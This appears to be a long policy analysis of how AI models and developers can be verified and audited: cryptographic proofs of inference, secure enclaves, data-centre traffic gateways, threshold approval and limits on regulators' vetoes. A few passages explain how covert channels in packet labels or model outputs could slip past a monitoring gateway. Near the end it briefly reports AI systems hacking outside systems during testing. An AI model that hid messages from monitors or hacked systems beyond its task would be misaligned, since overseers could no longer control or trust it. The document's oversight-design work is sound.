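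Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes a description of FlashProve as "intermediate progress", which seems fair. By default, each proof covers only the model's single most likely next token, and the published tests stop at 1,024 tokens. Chatbots often choose at random among likely tokens, and FlashProve cannot confirm that a provider followed the rules for doing so.

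*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole replies, including those random choices and the point where the model stopped. Proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights takes one chip 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. But these proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 would reveal them completely. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for auditing open-weight models.

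| System | Year | Largest model | What it proved | Time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | 2024 | 81 million weights | One run | About an hour, 128 processor cores | Yes |
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds, one AI chip | Yes |
| FlashProve | 2026 | 400 billion | Next token after a 1,024-token text | About 9 seconds on average, one AI chip | Yes |
| Sable | 2026 | 32 billion | A 4,096-token sequence | 92.5 seconds, one AI chip | No |

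Other groups have made different compromises. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers whole replies from small models such as GPT-2, and its proofs take one to four seconds to check. The proofs in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) stay the same size however many layers the model has. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the start-up Attestable announced in August that it had made practical proofs possible, although outsiders could not yet rerun its tests.

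A developer can avoid nearly all the computation of a complete proof by revealing a little of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to every intermediate value in a calculation, then reveals the values and weights along one path through the network. The commitment took about six thousandths of a second in a test where zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a complete proof. However, the verifier checks only a sample and sees a few real weights each time.

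AI chips round numbers, which creates a practical difficulty for all these systems, as it does for rerun training. FlashProve and Sable avoid it by proving facts about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version picked a different next token from the ordinary model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. An auditor who tests the whole-number version therefore has to make sure that the developer also gives customers that version.

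### Proving a test score or a fact about training data

FlashProve's one-token proofs suit multiple-choice tests, in which the answer can be a single letter. A test with 1,000 questions of about 1,000 tokens each would take one H100 about 2.6 hours and cost roughly $5. The auditor should send the questions only after the developer has committed to the weights, so that the developer can't train that model to pass. The developer could still train its next model on those questions, so the auditor needs a new test each time.

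The resulting score applies to the committed model, but customers may be using another one. Customers can check by asking for proofs with the answers they receive, or an auditor can ask for proofs for a random sample of requests. A proof also cannot show that the test was good or that the model performed as well as it could.

Proofs about training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that the proof for one challenge of 512 tokens took 15.7 seconds with its smallest model, which has 125 million weights, and 130.6 seconds with its largest, which has 13 billion. Committing to the largest model's weights took about another half hour. A training run on ten trillion tokens contains about 20 billion such samples, so a developer could prove only a tiny fraction of them, much as a verifier reruns only a few segments of a training log. Proving that banned material appears nowhere in the data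 is even harder, because the developer would have to prove both that a search of all the data found none and that the model trained on nothing else.

People who accept one of these proofs have to trust the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, but not a chip maker or a laboratory. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to prove that its protocol accepts only true statements and keeps the weights secret. Pogorelec notes that the team does not guarantee an exact match between its paper, the Lean version and the program people run, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

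### An audit inside a sealed processor

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. It can keep the auditor's questions secret from the developer as well as the model secret from the auditor. An audit could work as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a testing program. Both read its code and calculate its hash.
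2. A computer loads the program into an enclave. The processor hashes what it has loaded and signs the result with its attestation key, a secret key that never leaves the chip.
3. Each side checks that the hash matches the agreed program and that the chip maker has vouched for the key.
4. The developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
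5. The program runs the test and releases a signed statement with the score, a hash of the weights and a hash of the questions. It then erases everything else.

The hash of the weights lets the auditor confirm later that the developer released the same model. Because the developer never sees the questions, the auditor can reuse them.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype for such audits in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and ran standard safety tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues found that the H100's protected mode slowed typical language model requests by less than 7%, and large models by almost nothing. An enclave therefore needs far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, and it can run the ordinary version of the model.

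Enclaves can also be used to answer questions about a company's records. The low-trust draft describes a system called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files inside an enclave and can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits of information. Someone who could ask unlimited questions could still piece together a secret, so the two sides need to agree on a limit.

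The weak point is the attestation key, because anyone who checks the signed score must trust the chip maker that the key belongs to a genuine enclave. A dishonest chip maker, or a spy who had stolen its signing keys, could certify an ordinary computer as an enclave, and that computer could then read the model or sign a false score. Researchers have repeatedly broken into commercial enclaves, in some cases extracting the attestation keys.

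A chip maker vouches for enclaves much as a certificate authority vouches for websites, but few companies make AI chips with enclaves. If regulators accepted only scores from enclaves, Nvidia could stop a developer's audits by withdrawing its approval of the keys in the developer's chips, and the US government could order it to do so. Running the same test on chips from two makers would protect against a false score from one of them, but if regulators required both signatures, either maker could still block an audit by refusing to sign. A public log of every key that a chip maker approves or withdraws would at least expose such decisions, as certificate logs do.

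### Devices that rivals do not have to trust together

Rival governments are unlikely to trust the same chip maker. According to the low-trust draft, they probably would not rely on a commercial supplier to resist foreign governments, or even its own government. A chip designed specially for both sides would not solve the problem either. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found no single technique that could rule out sabotage by a very capable adversary. The paper proposes a design that lets each side rely on its own processors and check the other side's.

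All traffic between a data centre and the outside world passes through a gateway, which hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator takes the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and reports whether the results agree. As with a training log, a few thousand random checks would probably expose an operator that had misreported 0.1% of its records.

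Both sides can monitor the gateway because it uses optical splitters, pieces of fused glass fibre that send a copy of the light down a second cable. The operator uses its copy to confirm that only correct hashes go to the verifier. The verifier uses another splitter to check that the operator has not altered the hashes. Both sides can inspect the splitters, which have no electronics in which to hide anything.

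An operator could also hide messages in the technical labels on each packet of data. For example, a computer can send one secret bit by choosing port 5000 or port 5001 for a connection. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway therefore replaces such labels with random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so the operator cannot use their timing as a code.

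Storage would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

Nobody has built the gateway yet, and the design has a serious gap. Reruns may not match exactly, so an operator can hide information in the model's answers, at about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact reruns could close the gap. Even then, the gateway would only stop an operator from getting the results of secret work out through the cables. It would not detect the work itself, and guards and sensors would have to make sure there was no other way out, such as a hidden radio.

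The low-trust draft, apparently by the same lead author, extends this design to a full system for an agreement between countries such as the United States and China. At least three small computer clusters would sit inside the inspected data centre, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each would rerun the sampled work separately, and a result would leave the building only if all three agreed. Nuclear inspectors have used a similar idea in a device called CIVET, which analyses radiation data from a warhead and shows them only whether the warhead passed.

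Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace these clusters. Even at zkLLM's 2024 speed, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion weights. If the proofs would detect any violation and all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

The author invited readers to find mistakes in the draft, and they found some. One reader objected that exact reruns would force developers to freeze or rebuild much of their software, which would push serious work towards unmonitored computers. The author replied that exact results are already normal when running a finished model on a fixed setup. The reader accepted this but thought exact results were much harder to get in training.

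False alarms are a harder problem. A failed match could be caused by cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray, and AI inspectors that judge what a model was used for will also make mistakes. If false alarms were frequent, the verifier might stop taking alarms seriously, and a cheat could hide among them. The draft leaves it to a later agreement to decide how alarms are investigated, and it does not try to find secret data centres.

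### Costs, trust and the power to stop

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave | Traffic hashes and joint reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Committed weights and the verifier's questions | The developer's model and the auditor's secret test | All traffic in and out of a data centre |
| What comes out | An answer and a proof | A signed score | Hashes, then a verdict on samples |
| What stays secret | Weights | Weights and test questions | Weights and customers' data |
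| Extra cost | 72 to 94 times the normal computation with FlashProve | Under 7% for typical requests on an H100 | Storage below 1% of the data centre's cost, plus reruns and guards |
| Maturity | Open-source prototypes | Chips on sale, audit prototypes | Designs only |
| Whom to trust | Whoever wrote the checking program | The chip maker | Each side's own devices, and the guards |

For a domestic audit today, an enclave is probably the most practical choice, with zero-knowledge proofs for the few claims that matter most. The computation needed for proofs has fallen so quickly that this could change within a year or two. Between rival states, few people on one side would trust an enclave from the other side's chip maker.

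These methods limit what an authority can see, but they do not by themselves limit its power to block a model's release. Suppose the ministry in the Larkfield example lets the company launch a model only with a zero-knowledge proof that the model scored below 20% on a hacking test. The ministry never sees the weights, but it still chooses the test and the pass mark, and next year it could lower the mark to 10% or add a test of political opinions. Privacy could even make such a rule easier to enact, because developers could no longer object that it exposed their secrets.

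Some of these designs also create new ways to stop a developer. In the low-trust draft, any one of the three parties could block a clean result by making its cluster disagree. The gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues receives and resends every packet, so disabling it could cut off the whole data centre. A splitter on its own carries less risk, since the original signal continues along the cable whatever happens to the copy.

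Proofs that anyone can check give a developer some protection. If the ministry rejected a valid proof, Larkfield could publish it, and a court, a rival laboratory or a newspaper could confirm within a minute that the model had passed. The ministry could no longer cite weak evidence as its reason for refusing. But Larkfield could launch only if the law made a valid proof sufficient or let someone else overrule the ministry.

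## Dividing authority so that no single body can block

One way to let someone overrule the ministry is threshold approval, which requires consent from any k of n independent parties before an action can go ahead. If Larkfield needed approval from any three of five bodies, the ministry could vote against its model and the company could still launch with three of the other four votes. How well this works depends partly on how many votes the rule requires, but more on whether the five bodies decide independently.

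### How many parties should have to agree

A party is captured if someone else controls its vote, whether through bribes, threats or the power to dismiss its staff. If approval requires k of n parties, any k captured parties can approve something that the rest would refuse. Blocking something that the rest would approve takes n − k + 1 captured parties, because that leaves fewer than k honest ones.

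Suppose there are five parties, and each has a 10% chance of capture that doesn't depend on the others. If the rule is unanimity, the chance that all five are honest is 0.9^5, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one captured party can block everything. Under a 3-of-5 rule, both misuse and blocking take three captured parties, and the chance of having at least three is:

10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.86%

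| Votes needed | Chance that captured parties can approve | Chance that captured parties can block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A single office with the same 10% risk would be about twelve times as likely as the 3-of-5 panel to fail in either way. A legislature that fears a dangerous approval more than a wrongful refusal could require 4 of 5 approvals and accept the higher risk of blocking.

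The risk is much higher if one event can capture every member. A 5% chance that all five fall together, for example because they answer to the same president, raises the 3-of-5 figure from 0.86% to about 5.8%. Making members more independent reduces this risk more than adding members does. A 5-of-9 panel would cut the independent part of the risk to 0.09%, but the total would still be 5.1%. Halving the shared risk to 2.5% would bring the total for the original five-member panel down to 3.3%.

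In the United States, independent parties have become harder to find inside the federal government. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without the grounds Congress required. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court treated the central bank differently the same day, voting 5–4 to let a Federal Reserve governor stay in office while her case continues and citing a national tradition of protecting central banking from politics.

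After that ruling, five federal regulators might amount to little more than one party. A panel of a federal office, a state government, a private auditor, a foreign testing institute and a judge would share fewer weaknesses, though each member has its own. An auditor may want the developer's business, and a foreign government may want its own companies to catch up.

### Signatures for large training runs

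Hardware could enforce a threshold rule. Licensing designs in which a chip stops working without a fresh licence would need little change, except that the chip would require valid signatures from three of the five bodies. Alternatively, the five bodies could use a threshold signature, which any three can produce together without anyone ever holding the whole key. Clipper lacked this protection because its two key components had to be combined into a complete key in one machine.

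The mathematics is easiest to see with a 2-of-3 rule. Two points fix a straight line, so let the secret be the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. If the secret is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the three parties receive the heights 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line and find 7, but one alone can draw a line through its point to any height at all. A 3-of-5 rule uses a curve that takes three points to fix. (Real systems do this with whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing.)

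Ansari describes a related proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which combines limits on a chip's total operations with offline licences and a chip registry. None of this is close to being used, and Ansari cites an assessment that no working prototypes of on-chip controls exist.

Designers also have to choose what happens when nobody signs. Under a licence system, three slow offices can stop a training run without deciding to. The law could instead let a run continue unless three of the five offices sign an order to stop it. The chance of capture would be the same 0.86%, but slow offices could no longer block a run. The drawback is that an owner could disconnect the chips from the network and never receive the order, whereas a chip that needs a fresh licence stops by itself. Reversing the default seems the better choice for a domestic law, because a government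 can send inspectors to a data centre that ignores an order, but that may not be possible between rival states.

### Buterin's switch for every chip at once

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a lock on computing hardware that nobody could use against a single company. He would rather rely on legal liability for the harm AI causes, but offers the lock in case the world needs something stronger, such as the ability to cut worldwide computing power by 90–99% for a year or two while people prepare for a dangerous development.

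Under Buterin's proposal, each industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that lets it run only if three major international bodies have all signed that week. At least one of the three would have to have no military ties. The signatures would not name any device, so a signature that kept one chip running would keep them all running. Chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. Consumer devices would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them.

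He thinks a lock that cannot distinguish between chips would make it difficult for governments to exempt their own armed forces from safety laws, as they tend to do. He also objects that export controls rest on trusting one side and not the other, and prefers a lock because it would limit everyone equally.

Requiring all three signatures makes the chips very easy to stop. If each body has a 10% chance of capture, there is a 27% chance that at least one is captured and could halt AI computing worldwide. The chips could also stop by accident. If each body had a 0.1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, because of a strike or a software fault, there would be about a 14% chance of a stoppage at some point in a year. A 2-of-3 rule would reduce these figures to 2.8% and less than 0.02%. But a body that saw a real emergency would then have to persuade another to withhold its signature too.

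A switch that can only stop all industrial AI chips together is harder to use for favouritism than one that can stop particular models. In June 2026 the commerce secretary could take two models offline while their competitors carried on. With only Buterin's lock, he would have had to stop every industrial AI chip, including those used by American companies and the armed forces, and he would almost certainly not have done it. The signatures the lock requires are also short enough to read out over the telephone, so a government would struggle to keep them from a company it disliked.

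The scheme works less well for other dangers. Nobody would shut down the world's AI data centres over one model with weak safeguards, so officials would still want narrower powers, and those are the ones they could abuse. A country with few AI data centres would also lose little from a shutdown, so it could threaten to withhold its signature unless it got concessions. The lock would apply to all chips together only as long as nobody could change its software to recognise individual devices. A government might also order chips without the lock for its own use, which is why Buterin wants random inspections. He accepts that the scheme has flaws and could only gain time, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

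A collective switch has merit as a last resort against a worldwide danger, preferably with a rule that no single body can trigger it. But it doesn't replace dividing authority over ordinary decisions about particular models.

### Several auditors, and who accredits them

Most of those decisions will depend on an auditor's report. Even with several competing auditors, the office that accredits them could still be a chokepoint. Legislators could let two or more bodies accredit auditors, such as different states that recognise each other's approvals. They could also fix the length of an accreditation and require a hearing before anyone withdraws it early.

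Competition among auditors helps only if they can get the access they need. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires the companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

A law also has to specify how thorough an audit must be. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems that matches the best current practice. They recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI, but want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. An AAL-2 audit uses more confidential information, relies less on what the company says, and looks at risks across the whole company. An AAL-4 audit would be continuous and able to withstand deliberate deception.

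Such a scale makes it harder to pass off a quick check as a deep one, and a statute could accept a report from any auditor who reaches the stated level. But an official could misuse the scale by requiring an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit before release. Nobody can yet carry out either, so the rule would effectively ban new frontier models.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing systems, mostly American, to see when governments do the work themselves. It divides an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only judges the auditors. Public bodies tend to be more involved where a failure could harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, checking is expensive and the information is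 sensitive.

The study describes who audits in each industry and, on that basis, recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could handle most audits of governance and security, as well as tests that only send a model questions. The study does not measure which arrangement works best, so it is fairly weak support for this recommendation. The recommendation would also give the most sensitive access to the party with the most power to misuse it. A possible remedy is to assign the study's three steps to different bodies. If a public institute ran the tests but an independent panel judged the results, the institute could not fail a model by itself.

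Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, would leave more of the auditing to private bodies. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, he wrote that the executive order had in practice created involuntary licensing and that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Readers' comments on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, suggest he proposed that independent organisations audit companies rather than individual models, including how a company controls AI that helps build better AI.

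One argument for auditing a company rather than its models is that the company releases and alters models all the time, but its decision-making changes more slowly. An auditor of the company also has fewer chances to delay a launch. But several readers pointed out that auditing a company against a safety framework it wrote itself is circular. Ball apparently accepted this and expected the frameworks to converge with experience. One reader suggested that auditors look for sacrifices the company made, such as an improvement it gave up for safety, because a company with a permissive framework would have few to show.

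Ball argues more broadly that a small circle of officials with little context will make brittle decisions, according to the summary in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. As the title indicates, he now works for OpenAI, which such audits would cover.

Congress has begun to consider a national system. The 4 June draft of the Great American AI Act would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats opposed it within hours. A narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It has sponsors from both parties and would place heavier duties on larger developers, including independent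 audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed mandatory audits in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The sponsors want uniform rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Uniform rules would spare developers duplicate work, but the patchwork has some value for dividing authority, because state governments have their own voters and courts, and a president cannot dismiss their officials. A law could require one national audit report and let several states read and act on it.

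The Great American AI Act builds on the independent verification organisation model, in which a government sets goals and approves private bodies to check whether companies meet them. Fathom, the group behind the model, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that outsiders currently depend almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them. By contrast, Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) warns of "illusions of independence".

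### What happened to accountants and rating agencies

The campaign group Transparency Coalition says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that AI auditors will work like financial accounting firms. Companies choose and pay those firms, so an auditor who upsets a client may lose income. Critics can cite Arthur Andersen, which earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other services, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts.

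Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict, because the banks that created mortgage securities paid for the ratings. The US government's inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Some of those downgrades reflect a fall in house prices that few people expected, not just leniency.

Clients can also shop for a friendly auditor. Clive Lennox (2000) estimated what opinions British companies would have received if they had made the opposite decision about changing auditors, and concluded that they shopped successfully. Having ten AI auditors to choose from protects a developer well against a hostile one, but also gives it ten chances to find a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would limit this with standard terms of engagement. A simpler protection is to require developers to disclose every auditor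 they have approached and every audit they have ended early.

Even a market with free entry may end up with very few firms. Four accounting firms audit nearly all of the largest listed American companies, and three agencies issue more than 90% of credit ratings. A fifth large accounting firm, Andersen, collapsed in 2002 after it was convicted of obstructing justice in the Enron case. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its staff. That same year, prosecutors settled a tax-shelter case against KPMG for $456 million rather than put the firm on trial, and many observers thought they feared leaving only three large firms. A concentrated market can therefore give each auditor more power over its clients and also make it too important to punish.

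There is good evidence that changing how auditors are assigned, paid and checked makes their reports more accurate. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned pollution auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than others to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. In AI auditing, the method would probably work best for tests that a second auditor can repeat, since a judgement about a company's safety culture is harder to recheck than a smoke measurement.

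The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to audits, and pay them from an industry fee that companies opt into. This would address both lenient auditing and shopping for auditors. But the clearinghouse would have no competitor, and it could punish a developer by sending a hostile auditor or by sending none. Assigning auditors at random, using a public number that nobody could predict, would remove much of that discretion. A deadline for each assignment would remove more, and someone other than the clearinghouse should accredit auditors.

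Auditors can become dependent on whoever funds them. AVERI, the auditing organisation where Brundage works, took no payment for an audit involving Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research. This removes one conflict of interest but seems hard to extend to a whole industry. Rasser would fund reviewers with public money instead of industry fees so that they do not depend on the companies, but they would then depend on Congress.

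Accountants can also check a company's claims against records it made at the time. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that it doesn't provide for truly independent verification or such records. Training logs with published hashes would supply some of these records.

### Limits on how anyone can say no

Developers need to know what they will be judged on, however many bodies share the decision. An essay in Lawfare argues that an arbitrary process with unknown standards and contested legal authority is unlikely to improve safety reliably. A law should state which dangers count, what kind of test is used and what the pass mark is, though the individual test questions can stay secret.

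A deadline protects developers from an office that never answers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Ball's argument that a frontier model has only a few months before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week of delay is expensive. American merger law offers a precedent. Companies notify the government of a large merger, normally wait 30 days, and then may go ahead unless officials object. To stop the merger, officials usually have to persuade a judge. But they can lengthen the wait by asking for more information, so an AI law should allow only one such request.

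If the office is short of staff, automatic release could let a dangerous model reach the public untested. Rasser reports that CAISI, the federal testing centre, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so for these models the law could set a longer deadline and let the office ask a court for one extension.

Rasser wants the agency to publish unclassified findings and to bear the burden of proof. Written reasons give a court something to review and let other developers see whether officials treated a similar model differently. Court review is worth little, however, if an order remains in force throughout a long appeal. An expiry date solves this only if the order can still expire while the appeal is pending.

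Officials could also record each decision in an append-only log built like those for website certificates. Each entry would include the dates of the request and the answer, the bodies that voted and their reasons. If the reasons were classified, the log would contain only a hash of them, which a judge could later use to confirm that nobody had rewritten them. Anyone could use the dates to calculate whether one company's models waited longer than another's.

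A log won't include a telephone call that officials don't enter in it, and the request to limit GPT-5.6 came without a formal order. In the certificate system, browsers reject any certificate that lacks a log's receipt. A law could similarly void any order that lacks a receipt, and it could protect companies that disclose informal requests. Officials could still apply pressure in private, but a company could ignore it at less risk.

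### The case for a fast veto

Deadlines, votes and hearings take time, and some dangers may require a faster response. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed last summer that their AI had hacked outside systems during testing. The Institute for Law and AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* adds that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, and cites an Axios report that developers and researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. The institute's piece argues that nobody knows how to keep the most capable systems reliably under human control and that the sensible response is to slow down.

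If a model were helping someone attack a power grid, a 3-of-5 vote next week would come too late. The developer may also be the wrong party to decide, because it loses money every hour its model is offline. These are strong reasons to let somebody act quickly and alone, but they do not show that the same person should be able to keep the model offline.

The hacking incidents also happened during testing, so a power to delay a model's release would not have prevented them. An emergency power would have to cover a developer's internal use as well. That would make it more intrusive, which is another reason to limit how long it lasts.

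Under Rasser's proposal, a credible and acute threat would trigger a 72-hour review. The agency could then issue a temporary order, and would need independent validation and a written decision within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. Critics doubt that anyone can review a frontier model in three days, but Rasser replies that the agency would only check one specific claim against results it already had from pre-release testing.

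He also wants remedies to match the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require a patch and monitoring, while a more serious one might require serving fewer customers and logging use more closely. Officials would restrict access temporarily if someone could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk ability, and would use a full emergency order only for an acute threat to national security.

Because Rasser's order comes after the review, the model could remain online for up to three days. For the fastest threats, a law could reverse the sequence:

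1. Any one of five designated bodies can stop a model for 72 hours, after entering a written reason in the log.
2. The developer receives the evidence at once, or a cleared representative does if it is classified.
3. The stop ends automatically unless three of the five bodies vote to extend it, for no more than 30 days.
4. Only a court can extend it beyond that.
5. Nobody can stop the same model again without new evidence.

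With the earlier figures, there is a 41% chance that at least one captured body could impose the 72-hour stop, but only a 0.86% chance that captured bodies could extend it by themselves. The rule keeps the risk of a long abuse low but leaves a fairly high risk of a short one. Under such a rule, the order Anthropic received on a Friday afternoon in June would have ended the following Monday afternoon unless two other bodies had agreed with the Commerce Department.

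The fifth condition is essential, because otherwise a captured body could issue a new stop every three days. It matters just as much who has to confirm an extension. A national emergency in the United States expires after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 every year since.
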